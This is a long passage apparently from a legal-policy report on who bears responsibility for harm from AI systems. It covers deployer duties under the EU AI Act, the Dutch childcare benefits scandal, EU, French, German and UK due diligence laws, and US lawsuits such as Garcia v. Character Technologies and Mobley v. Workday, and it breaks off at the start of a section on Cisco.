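The deployer is usually the organisation closest to the harm. It decides what to use the system for, whose cases go through it, and what happens to people who get a bad result. It also decides whether a person checks the result and how much time they have to do so. A company earlier in the supply chain may have made a serious mistake, but that mistake normally harms people through a decision by the deployer.

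### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The authority ran its own model, so no vendor stood between it and the parents. Several of its decisions turned a risk score into a disaster for families:

1. **What the model looked at.** One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory.
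2. **Who checked the score.** An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International, which investigated the system in 2021, reported that the official received no explanation of why a score was high.
3. **What followed.** The tax authority stopped payments while it investigated. For years it demanded the whole benefit back even for small errors, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.
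4. **How parents could object.** Many could not find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered. It later recognised more than 40,000 as victims and offered them at least €30,000 each. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

These figures include parents whom officials singled out in other ways, such as for using a childminding agency under suspicion, so they do not measure the harm done by the model alone. The repayment rule, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, also caused much of the harm. If the authority had responded to a high score by phoning the parent to ask for the missing document, the model's scores would still have been discriminatory, but far fewer families would have fallen into debt.

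### Article 26: duties when using a high-risk system

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk systems in their work. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, summarise its duties. The main ones require a deployer to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
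- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if necessary;
- keep the system's automatic records, for at least six months in most cases;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

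Public authorities must register their use of high-risk AI systems. A deployer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's heavier duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act.

The Dutch model would probably count as high-risk today, because the Act covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. An official who did not know why a score was high could hardly have provided real oversight. However, Article 26 would not have covered the repayment rule, because it governs how an organisation uses a system. A harsh policy can do great damage even when everyone follows the instructions.

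### Article 27: who must assess the effect on rights

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and how people will oversee it. They must also set out what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority that supervises compliance with the Act.

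| Deployer | Must it do the assessment? |
|---|---|
| Public body using a high-risk system, for example in welfare or education | Yes |
| Private company using one to provide a public service | Yes |
| Bank scoring customers' creditworthiness, or insurer pricing life or health cover | Yes |
| Other private company, such as a shop ranking job applicants | No |
| Operator using AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply | No |
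| Organisation using AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | No |
| Organisation using a system that is not high-risk | No |

The exemption for private employers is the most surprising, since the Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. These employers still have their duties under Article 26, and the UN and OECD standards expect them to assess harm to applicants. But they don't have to send an assessment to anyone, so a regulator may learn of a problem only after applicants complain.

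Ferrigno and colleagues note that a deployer could read Article 27 as requiring it only to check whether each use might break a legal duty. They argue that the assessment should also consider the effect on rights directly. The difference would have mattered in the Netherlands, where the courts accepted the repayment rule. A lawyer checking for breaches might therefore have approved it, but someone who considered what a sudden debt of €30,000 does to a family with small children would have had reason to object.

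The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, allows deployers to reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they have done under data protection law. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire to simplify the work. This will save small public bodies effort, though a form can also encourage staff to copy last year's answers.

### When the duties begin

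The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 26 and 27, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and welfare. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time.

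Some systems will remain exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and apparently owe applicants none of the protections in Article 26. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

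A weaker duty to support staff's understanding of AI applies in the meantime. Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that this duty does not require any particular level of knowledge, and that deployers of high-risk systems will still have to meet the stricter training requirement in Article 26. Data protection and discrimination law already apply. The UN standards have covered the question of who might be hurt since 2011, so an organisation that waits for the AI Act to ask it is well behind them.

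### What the UN experts found in 2025

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, examined governments and companies that buy AI but do not develop it. Its *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) drew on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations, and found that deployers often knew little about their own use of AI or the harm it might do. Many companies had barely begun to look for such harm, and governments had mostly analysed it after it happened.

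One of its examples is another Dutch system, SyRI, which searched for benefit fraud until a court stopped it in 2020. The Dutch government set up a public register of algorithms in 2022. In Nigeria, an emergency cash scheme during the pandemic used automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, which the Working Group says may have excluded people. The poorest households are the least likely to have either, so the criteria may have worked against the purpose of the scheme.

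Some deployers also denied that the responsibility was theirs. Spain's national football league was fined over an alleged failure to assess the privacy risks of biometric identification in stadiums. It replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

The Working Group stresses that people can rarely avoid a public service the way they might avoid a shop. It wants governments to notify people before using AI on them, register the systems that public bodies and companies use, and put the burden of proof on the deployer when someone claims to have been harmed. It also criticises the AI Act because its fundamental rights impact assessments do not lead to a clear limit beyond which a deployer must stop.

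The experts collected examples but did not measure how often deployers fail, and some of their examples of good practice rest on submissions or on companies' own statements. They also concentrated on systems built for a single task, so their findings provide less evidence about an organisation that buys a general chatbot and keeps finding new uses for it.

### What states owe when they use AI

A government that uses AI has stronger duties than a private deployer, because human rights treaties bind it directly. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a report that the UN human rights office published on 18 June 2026 recommends that states publish their impact assessments, keep public registers of the AI they use, and let people contest a decision and have a person review it.

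According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office also advises states not to use an AI system in an area such as welfare, policing or border control if they cannot effectively reduce the risks there. It asks for independent impact assessments and continued monitoring when public bodies buy AI from private companies.

García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that under this approach a state's duty depends on whether it knew or ought to have known about a risk. He notes that researchers have already documented bias and automated errors, and concludes that the state in effect has to show that a system is safe before using it. After the Dutch scandal, a welfare ministry could hardly claim that discrimination by a fraud model was unforeseeable.

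García Salamanca also identifies the main weakness, which is that the office proposes no binding way to make an unwilling government comply. Courts and national regulators will have to do most of the enforcement.

### What a deployer cannot see

A deployer is responsible for its use of a system it may be unable to examine. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes an employer in this position, where the vendor keeps the model's documentation and data. Worker representatives and regulators may not be able to inspect the system either.

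Changing supplier is often expensive, and Marciniak adds that several apparently competing products may depend on the same cloud company or chip maker. His research review explains how this dependence arises but does not measure how many deployers cannot avoid it.

Public buyers have little time to question a vendor's claims and often lack the expertise, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. Checks at a control point in the supply chain, such as a large developer, cannot replace the buyer's own questions.

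But the deployer also knows things that the vendor does not, including what happens after the system produces a score, who complains, and which decisions it later has to reverse. Even a small council that cannot inspect the model's parameters can count how many of the people it investigated had done nothing wrong.

### Contracts, tests and refusal

Before signing a contract, buyers can ask for much of what they need, including test results for different groups of people, notice before the vendor changes the model, access to records, help with investigating complaints, and a way to end the contract without losing data. Public Buyers Community (2024) argues that states are obliged to ensure the technology they buy for essential services does not harm people, and points to contract terms as one way to influence suppliers.

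Standard terms save each buyer from writing its own. Chile asks suppliers in its public tender documents for statistical measures of fairness, analyses of bias and extra data protection. The EU published model clauses for public buyers in 2023. At a Human Rights Council meeting recorded in GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), the Working Group's chair said that even countries that develop no AI can put such requirements into their tenders. A small firm buying ordinary office software will rarely get special terms, but it can compare what vendors publish or buy jointly with other buyers.

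The deployer should also test the system on its own cases, because a vendor's claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose a vendor says its fraud model is right 95% of the time, and a benefits office uses it to check 100,000 recipients, of whom 1,000 are cheating. The model flags 900 of the cheats, along with 5% of the 99,000 honest recipients, which is 4,950 people. It classifies 94,950 people correctly, or about 95%, as the vendor claimed. But about 85% of the 5,850 people it flags are honest.

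The office can find this out in a trial, without changing anyone's payments. The trial would also show how many reviewers the office needs. Checking 5,850 people at ten minutes each takes 975 hours, or about six months' work for one official. If that official has only one month, each person gets less than two minutes, and the human review becomes mostly a formality.

A trial should also compare groups, since the honest people the system flags may be mostly foreign or disabled. The amended AI Act lets deployers use sensitive personal data to look for bias when strictly necessary, but does not require them to. Other organisations may not have access to that data, so a deployer would have to send its findings to the vendor and keep the records.

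If the vendor will not answer reasonable questions, or the trial goes badly, the deployer can refuse to buy the system or buy it for a safer purpose. The benefits office might use the model to find recipients who are missing a document and offer them help, so a false alarm would only be an inconvenience.

### Is "the vendor told us it was safe" an adequate answer?

Deployers can rely to some extent on a vendor's assurance. The AI Act expects them to use the provider's information when they assess risks and, in similar cases, allows them to rely on an assessment the provider has already made. A clinic, for example, cannot search a model for every hidden fault, but if it asked for evidence, received a credible answer and saw no warning signs, it has probably done what it reasonably could about such faults.

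A vendor's assurance cannot cover the deployer's own choices, such as whether a benefits office reads its case files, hears appeals or stops payments too early. Even a good assurance goes out of date, because once complaints show a pattern, the deployer knows something the vendor may not have known when it gave the assurance.

How much checking is reasonable depends on the possible harm and the deployer's means. A café that uses AI to plan shifts can mostly trust the seller and listen to its staff. A ministry that uses AI to make decisions affecting whether families can pay their rent should see the test results, run its own trial and be ready to reject the system.

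The hardest case is a careful deployer whose vendor deceived it, for example with falsified test results. It deserves much less blame, but it is still the only organisation that can reverse its decisions. A benefits office should restore any payments it wrongly stopped at once, and argue with the vendor afterwards about who bears the cost.

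## Do supply chain due diligence laws cover harm from the use of AI?

Supply chain due diligence laws only partly cover harm from the use of AI. France and Germany have made human rights due diligence a legal duty for large companies, and the European Union will require it in all its member states from July 2029. Concern about factories, farms and mines drove most of these laws, so they deal mainly with a company's suppliers. They can cover a large company's own use of AI, but they offer much less to a person harmed by an AI developer's customer.

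### The EU directive after the 2026 cuts

In June 2024, the EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which covers harm to human rights and the environment. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so companies' duties will come from national law.

In February 2026, before any company had to comply, the EU cut the directive back. The amending law, *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, justifies this mainly on the grounds that the rules burden businesses and that the largest companies have the most influence over others and the most resources for due diligence. *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus*, an analysis by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, compares the old and new rules on fines and liability.

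| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Start of duties | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 for all |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
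| Right to sue for a breach | Every member state must provide one | Each member state decides |

*Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi et al., 2026) puts the number of companies still covered by the directive at 2,907, so nearly all companies with a responsibility under the UN and OECD standards will have no duty under the directive.

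### Which AI companies are large enough?

For a company based outside the EU, only sales in the EU count, and the number of employees doesn't matter. The explanatory text to the 2024 version, published by the Council of the EU, says that the legal concept of an employee comes from EU law and would be hard to apply abroad.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each sell far more in the EU than the threshold of €1.5 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic probably exceed it too, since their worldwide revenue is many times the threshold and only a modest share would have to come from the EU. For example, a developer with worldwide sales of €10 billion would exceed it if more than 15% of them were in the EU.

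An EU company has to exceed both the turnover and the employee threshold. The German software company SAP easily does. The French developer Mistral AI probably doesn't, because it appears to have far fewer than 5,000 employees. Because the employee threshold applies only to EU companies, an American developer with 800 employees and €2 billion of EU sales would have duties under the directive, while an EU competitor with 4,000 employees and the same sales would have none.

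A company must meet the conditions for two financial years in a row, which gives a fast-growing developer extra time before the directive applies. Most companies that modify models are much too small to be covered. Many deployers, such as banks, insurers and supermarket chains, are large enough, but benefits offices and police forces are not companies, so the directive does not cover them.

### The lost right to sue

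The 2024 version of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive required every member state to let people claim compensation from a company that harmed them by neglecting its due diligence. The EU deleted this requirement in 2026, arguing that liability was better left to national law. If a company is liable under national law, the state must still ensure full compensation.

Giesela Rühl, a German law professor, argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026) that member states should create such a right anyway, to keep the advantages of enforcement by private claims. She also thinks they should make sure victims can bring those claims in European courts. National law may otherwise leave a gap. In Luxembourg, a law firm found existing law insufficient to guarantee civil liability, according to woxx's *Il faut assurer l’effectivité de la directive* (2026).

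Germany's experience supports Rühl's argument. Its supply chain act relies on a public agency for enforcement and creates no new right to damages. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reports that the economics ministry has been systematically weakening the agency's checks. If victims could sue for damages under the act, they would depend less on the ministry's support for it.

Someone who sues over a failure of due diligence must first show that the company had a duty to look for that kind of harm. A tenant rejected by a landlord's AI software would gain nothing from a new right to sue the developer if the developer's duty did not cover how its customers use the software.

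### Is a customer's use part of the "chain of activities"?

The directive requires a company to examine its business partners only where they belong to its "chain of activities". The current text, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), divides this chain into two parts:

- **Upstream**, it includes what business partners do to help the company produce its goods or provide its services, including design, the supply of materials, and development of the product or service.
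- **Downstream**, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of the company's product, and only when a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf.

In the earlier case, a landlord rejects applicants with foreign-sounding names because of a tool that a software company built on a developer's hosted model. This harm seems to fall outside the developer's downstream chain for three reasons. The landlord is using the tool, and use is not a listed downstream activity. The software company works for its own profit, not on the developer's behalf. Hosted access looks like a service, while the downstream part mentions only products. The Council's explanatory text confirms that the chain should not include downstream partners' activities related to a company's services.

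Other forms of access do not change the result much. If a developer paid a contractor to install copies of its model in hospitals, the contractor might be distributing a product, although the directive does not define "product" and the term may not cover models. Even then, the developer would have to examine the contractor's work, such as how it treats its engineers, but not what the hospitals do with the model. A website that hosts an open-weight model might also be a distributor, but the people who download the model are not.

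The directive also excludes the distribution of products under export control, including some surveillance software, once a government has authorised their export. The Council's text notes that EU export rules already call for governments to consider the risk of repression. This is a safeguard, but it leaves the decision to a government that may have its own reasons for approving the sale, and it mainly concerns exports from the EU. It would do little about a sale to a police force inside the EU.

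The directive covers some harm from the use of AI even when it does not reach the developer, because it applies to the operations of very large companies that use AI themselves. A supermarket chain with 50,000 employees that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to look for discrimination, which the directive's list of rights prohibits in employment. An insurer that uses a model to decide claims may also have to look upstream at the developer, since the model helps it provide its service.

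### Do the developer's own operations offer another route?

A developer must also examine its own operations. If it runs a public chatbot that reveals users' private data, the directive should clearly apply, because the harm comes directly from the developer's own service and the directive's list of rights includes privacy.

Coverage is harder to establish when the harm passes through a customer. A rejected tenant could argue that the bias arose when the developer trained and tested the model, which are plainly the developer's own operations. Parts of the directive support this argument. The measures it requires include, where relevant, changes to a company's "design and distribution practices". Companies must also consider risks from their products and services, and may have to consult people whose rights those products directly affect. If the customer uses a model hosted by the developer,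 the developer's own service also produces every score.

The developer would reply that lawmakers deliberately left customers of services out of the chain. If "own operations" included everything anyone did with a product, the narrow downstream list would have no purpose.

Whether the directive covers harm from a customer's use of AI probably depends on where the harm comes from. Bias that a developer trained into its model can reasonably count as a result of the developer's own operations, even if it first hurts someone when a customer uses the model. A debt collector that instructs a sound model to write illegal threats is much closer to the customer conduct that lawmakers left out. The tenant faces a further obstacle, because the directive's list of rights names discrimination in employment but not in private housing. The directive also covers other rights in the treaties it lists, but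 only if the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk and other conditions are met.

Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, since the duties do not begin until 2029. The European Commission must issue guidelines on due diligence by July 2027, and could use them to explain whether safe design includes designing for foreseeable use by customers. It must also review the definition of the chain of activities by July 2031.

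### France, Germany and the United Kingdom

France passed the first general law of this kind in 2017. Its duty of vigilance applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their own activities, the companies they control, and the subcontractors and suppliers with whom they have an established relationship.

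The French law does not mention customers, but the words "own activities" may allow claims over harm that customers cause. In 2023 three campaign groups sued the bank BNP Paribas under the law over its financing of oil and gas companies. Their argument concerns the bank's own lending decisions, and a claimant could make a similar argument about a developer's decision to keep supplying an abusive customer. However, few developers of general models are French companies large enough for the law to apply.

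Germany's supply chain act has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, whatever their turnover. In *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, a legal opinion for Oxfam Germany, Brunk (2026) explains that the act already covers the supply chain "up to delivery to the end customer", so he expects the directive's downstream part to add little in practice. Because the act's supply chain ends at delivery, it doesn't include what a customer does with a model afterwards. The act also covers a company's own business, which raises the same question about design as the EU directive does.

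The German act may soon apply to very few companies. It now covers about 5,000, and Brunk cites a government estimate that only 150 companies based in Germany would meet the new EU thresholds. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) reports that the governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to limit the duties to a few large companies. The agreement did not itself change the law.

The directive allows Germany to narrow its supply chain act, but Schönfelder and Streibelt (2025) argue in *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* that doing so might violate the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which limits how far a state can reduce protection it has already given. Brunk also considers this question open.

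On 4 November 2026, the UK government promised to make human rights due diligence compulsory for UK companies with worldwide turnover above £350 million, and for foreign companies with UK turnover above that figure (Reynolds, 2026, *Responsible Business Conduct*, a statement by the business secretary). The plan sets no minimum number of employees, and its turnover threshold is much lower than the EU's, so the law could cover more AI companies. The government will introduce it "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

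| Law | Who has duties | Which business partners count | Are customers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | About 2,900 very large companies, from July 2029 | Suppliers, and firms that distribute, transport or store products for the company | Not for their use of a product |
| French duty of vigilance | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Controlled companies, and established subcontractors and suppliers | Not named |
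| German supply chain act | Companies with 1,000 employees in Germany, but the coalition plans to cut this | Suppliers, up to delivery to the end customer | Not after delivery |
| UK plan | Companies with turnover above £350 million | "Supply chains" | Not mentioned |

The British plan is the most open to change because Parliament has not yet considered a bill. Reynolds says the rules will align with the UN and OECD standards, which include customers. But he also describes the duty as covering a company's "operations and supply chains", and most of his statement concerns forced labour. Unless the bill is more specific, a developer could reasonably conclude that the duty does not extend to its customers.

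### The workers who label the data

Supply chain due diligence laws work better for people who help to make an AI system than for people harmed by its use. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, a note in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, examined more than a dozen existing and proposed due diligence laws. He argues that existing trade, labour and environmental laws help more against harm from making AI, which he calls "upstream". Harm from its use, which he calls "downstream", is harder to control because model parameters and reused data are difficult to regulate.

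One of his examples is the data labeling behind ChatGPT. In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed through the contractor Sama, to label text describing violence and sexual abuse so that it could train a tool to detect such material. The workers earned less than $2 an hour, and some described lasting psychological effects. OpenAI told the magazine that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health support.

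Under the EU directive, a data-labelling contractor belongs to the developer's upstream chain because labelling data is part of developing the product. The directive's list of rights includes safe and healthy working conditions and an adequate living wage. A developer large enough to have duties would have to look for risks to these rights and take appropriate measures, which might include paying the contractor more, allowing more time for the work, or paying for counselling. If it had caused harm jointly with the contractor, it would also have to help put it right.

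The developer's due diligence would clearly cover a worker who reads threats so that a model can learn to recognise them, because that person works for a supplier. It probably would not cover a debtor who receives a threat that the model wrote for a debt collector, though the debtor may be hurt just as badly.

Upstream coverage has gaps too. Johnston concludes that only some of the laws apply to AI companies, and notes that many focus more on physical goods than on services. He wants lawmakers to regulate AI supply chains more clearly, and companies to act without waiting for them.

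### Should the laws extend to customers?

Supporters of a wider duty can point to the UN and OECD standards on which lawmakers based these laws. Those standards cover a company's full value chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts*. The European Commission's first proposal did too, but some member states resisted. Van den Berghe and colleagues conclude that the narrower definition could leave significant harm from the use, sale and disposal of products unaddressed.

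This matters more for technology than for most goods. A shirt may come from a dangerous factory but rarely harms the person who wears it, whereas much of the serious harm from AI occurs after the sale. During the negotiations, a call published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre therefore asked the EU to include harm from the sale, deployment and use of technology "by themselves or others". It argued that voluntary standards gave technology companies too little reason to act. A common rule would also help careful developers, who now pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

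The main objection to covering harm from use is that a company has less control over its customers than over its suppliers. It can stop paying a factory that mistreats workers, but customers pay the company, and there may be thousands of them. This is a weak reason for having no duty at all when the developer hosts the model, because hosting gives it some control.

The burden might also be smaller than it sounds. The directive lets companies start with the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and a developer could prioritize among its customers in the same way. The directive also requires appropriate measures rather than perfect results. According to the 2026 amendments, a company that has met its obligations will not be penalized for missing a particular harm.

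Supply chain due diligence laws overlap only partly with the AI Act, which already gives developers and deployers duties according to their roles. A hosted model that writes threatening messages to debtors is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's information duties would not require the developer to investigate the threats. This weakens another objection, that a second set of rules could add paperwork without protecting anyone.

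A badly written duty could itself cause harm. Facing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a cautious developer might refuse to serve a refugee charity or a sexual health clinic because the subjects they deal with look risky, or might read far more of its customers' messages than necessary. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by limiting the duty to severe and foreseeable harm and by giving customers a chance to reply. For open-weight models, the duty would have to focus on the decision to release them.

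Member states may be able to act before the EU reconsiders. The 2026 amendments prevent them from adding to most of the core due diligence duties, but still allow stricter rules for specific products, services or situations. A country could probably require sellers of tenant-scoring software to examine how landlords use it. A duty on the whole AI industry would probably not be allowed, because the EU does not count rules for an entire sector as specific. The narrower law would still need to specify whether it also covered the developer of the general-purpose model inside the software.

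## When can an injured person sue a company further up the chain?

An injured person can sue a company further up the chain if existing law makes that company liable for its own part in the harm. The UN and OECD standards do not give anyone a claim in court, and the EU dropped its plan to guarantee a right to sue over poor due diligence. Claimants therefore have to bring AI cases under older law on negligence, defective products and discrimination.

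### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between countries and laws, but most claims against a supplier have three parts:

1. **Duty.** The supplier must have owed something to people like the claimant. In negligence, judges usually ask whether the supplier could foresee harm to them and whether the two were closely enough connected. Product liability and discrimination laws set the duty themselves.
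2. **Fault or defect.** A negligence claimant has to show carelessness. In strict product liability, a defect is enough, even if the maker was careful.
3. **Causation.** The harm must result from the supplier's failing, and another company's act must not have broken the connection.

Causation is often the hardest part when several companies are involved. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. The model's developer blames the software company for removing a warning, the software company blames the model, and both blame the pharmacy for not having a pharmacist check the answer. If a pharmacist had noticed the error and sent the answer anyway, a judge might hold only the pharmacy liable. If the pharmacist had trusted the product, as its makers could have expected, the suppliers' mistakes would still be a cause of the harm.

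### Garcia v. Character Technologies: Google as a supplier of components

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

The founders had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA, which Google refused to release publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Google denied any part in making the app. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson calling the two companies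 "entirely separate".

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google continue. At this stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective.

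Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Her claim against Google would have failed if she had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. The judge contrasted her allegations with an earlier case, in which designing car seats together with a car maker did not count as playing a substantial part in building them into the cars.

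Garcia's other main claim against Google was that it knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. This claim requires actual knowledge, so it isn't enough that Google should have known. Garcia relied on research by Google employees into the dangers of its chatbot models, and the judge accepted that this research could show knowledge. The judge also found that Google's services went beyond ordinary business support because Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

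On causation, the court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app's design, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). The defendants therefore could not avoid the claim just because the harm came through a conversation.

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). No court decided whether Google was liable. The order still shows how a developer could become a defendant over another company's product, although Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusually close. The claim would be weaker against a developer that gives thousands of customers the same hosted access, unless the model itself was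 defective.

### Mobley v. Workday: a software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

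In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed with Workday's argument that it only sells software and is not an employer. US discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and anyone who takes over a traditional employer task, such as rejecting applicants, on an employer's behalf is an agent. Judge Rita Lin found no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. She rejected Mobley's separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers.

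During the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the tool would not know this, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be the employers' agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Mobley's remaining claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that the software disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on this theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, so private lawsuits now matter more.

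In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, which can hold an agent liable for its own conduct, so plaintiffs do not have to prove that Workday's customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

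The case has now reached the question of evidence. The court provisionally let older applicants sue together in May 2025, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse further group claims that could cover millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- There is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined.
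- Each employer decides whether to switch the features on and whom to reject, so a judge would have to examine every job separately.
- The applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- The available data does not include applicants' ages, and the applicants' own expert gave no opinion on causation.

These are Workday's claims, and the judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The comparison between employers would be informative if the two groups offered similar jobs to similar applicants, but a rejection looks the same whether software or a person made the decision. Mobley has shown that a vendor can be the right company to sue. No one has yet proven that Workday's software harmed particular applicants, and Workday and its customers hold much of the evidence.

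### When is a general service too general?

In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a US anti-terrorism law that makes liable anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to such an attack. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to stop it.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an ISIS attack by letting the group use their platforms. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and found that the companies had only offered ISIS the same services as everyone else. The victim's relatives, who brought the case, had also failed to identify any legal duty to cut off customers after discovering illegal use. The Court said the result could differ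 if a supplier offers a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

The decision favors developers of general-purpose models and differs sharply from the UN standards. Under those standards, a developer contributes to the harm if it keeps serving a debt collector after receiving proof that its model writes illegal threats. An American court might instead ask whether the developer had in effect joined the collector's scheme. The claim would still be stronger than the one against Twitter, because proof about one customer's messages is much more specific than knowledge that some unidentified users are terrorists.

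Adapting a service to a customer can also expose a company to a lawsuit. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), a federal appeals court let a young trafficking victim sue the software company Salesforce over its work for Backpage, a website that carried the advertisements selling her. Salesforce had allegedly given Backpage personal support and advice that helped it grow. A US trafficking law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from a venture if that person knew or should have known it was engaged in trafficking.

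In *Doe v. Apple* (2024), former child miners and relatives of children killed in cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo unsuccessfully sued Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla under the same law. They argued that the companies knew about forced child labour in their supply chains for cobalt, which is used in batteries. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal. It held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain is an ordinary purchase and does not make the buyer a participant in a venture with the mines.

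These cases suggest that American courts pay more attention to how closely a company worked with the wrongdoer than to how much it might have known from a distance. A developer that sends engineers to improve a customer's product therefore faces more legal risk than one that sells standard access. This can discourage developers from giving useful help. An engineer who visits a hospital, for example, may be the only person who would notice a fault.

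### Cisco v. Doe: surveillance technology and international law

The technology company Cisco faced a more direct accusation. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, alleged that Cisco had designed and built parts of China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system to identify them. They said Cisco's marketing promoted the system for use against Falun Gong, and that officials used information from the system when torturing members.

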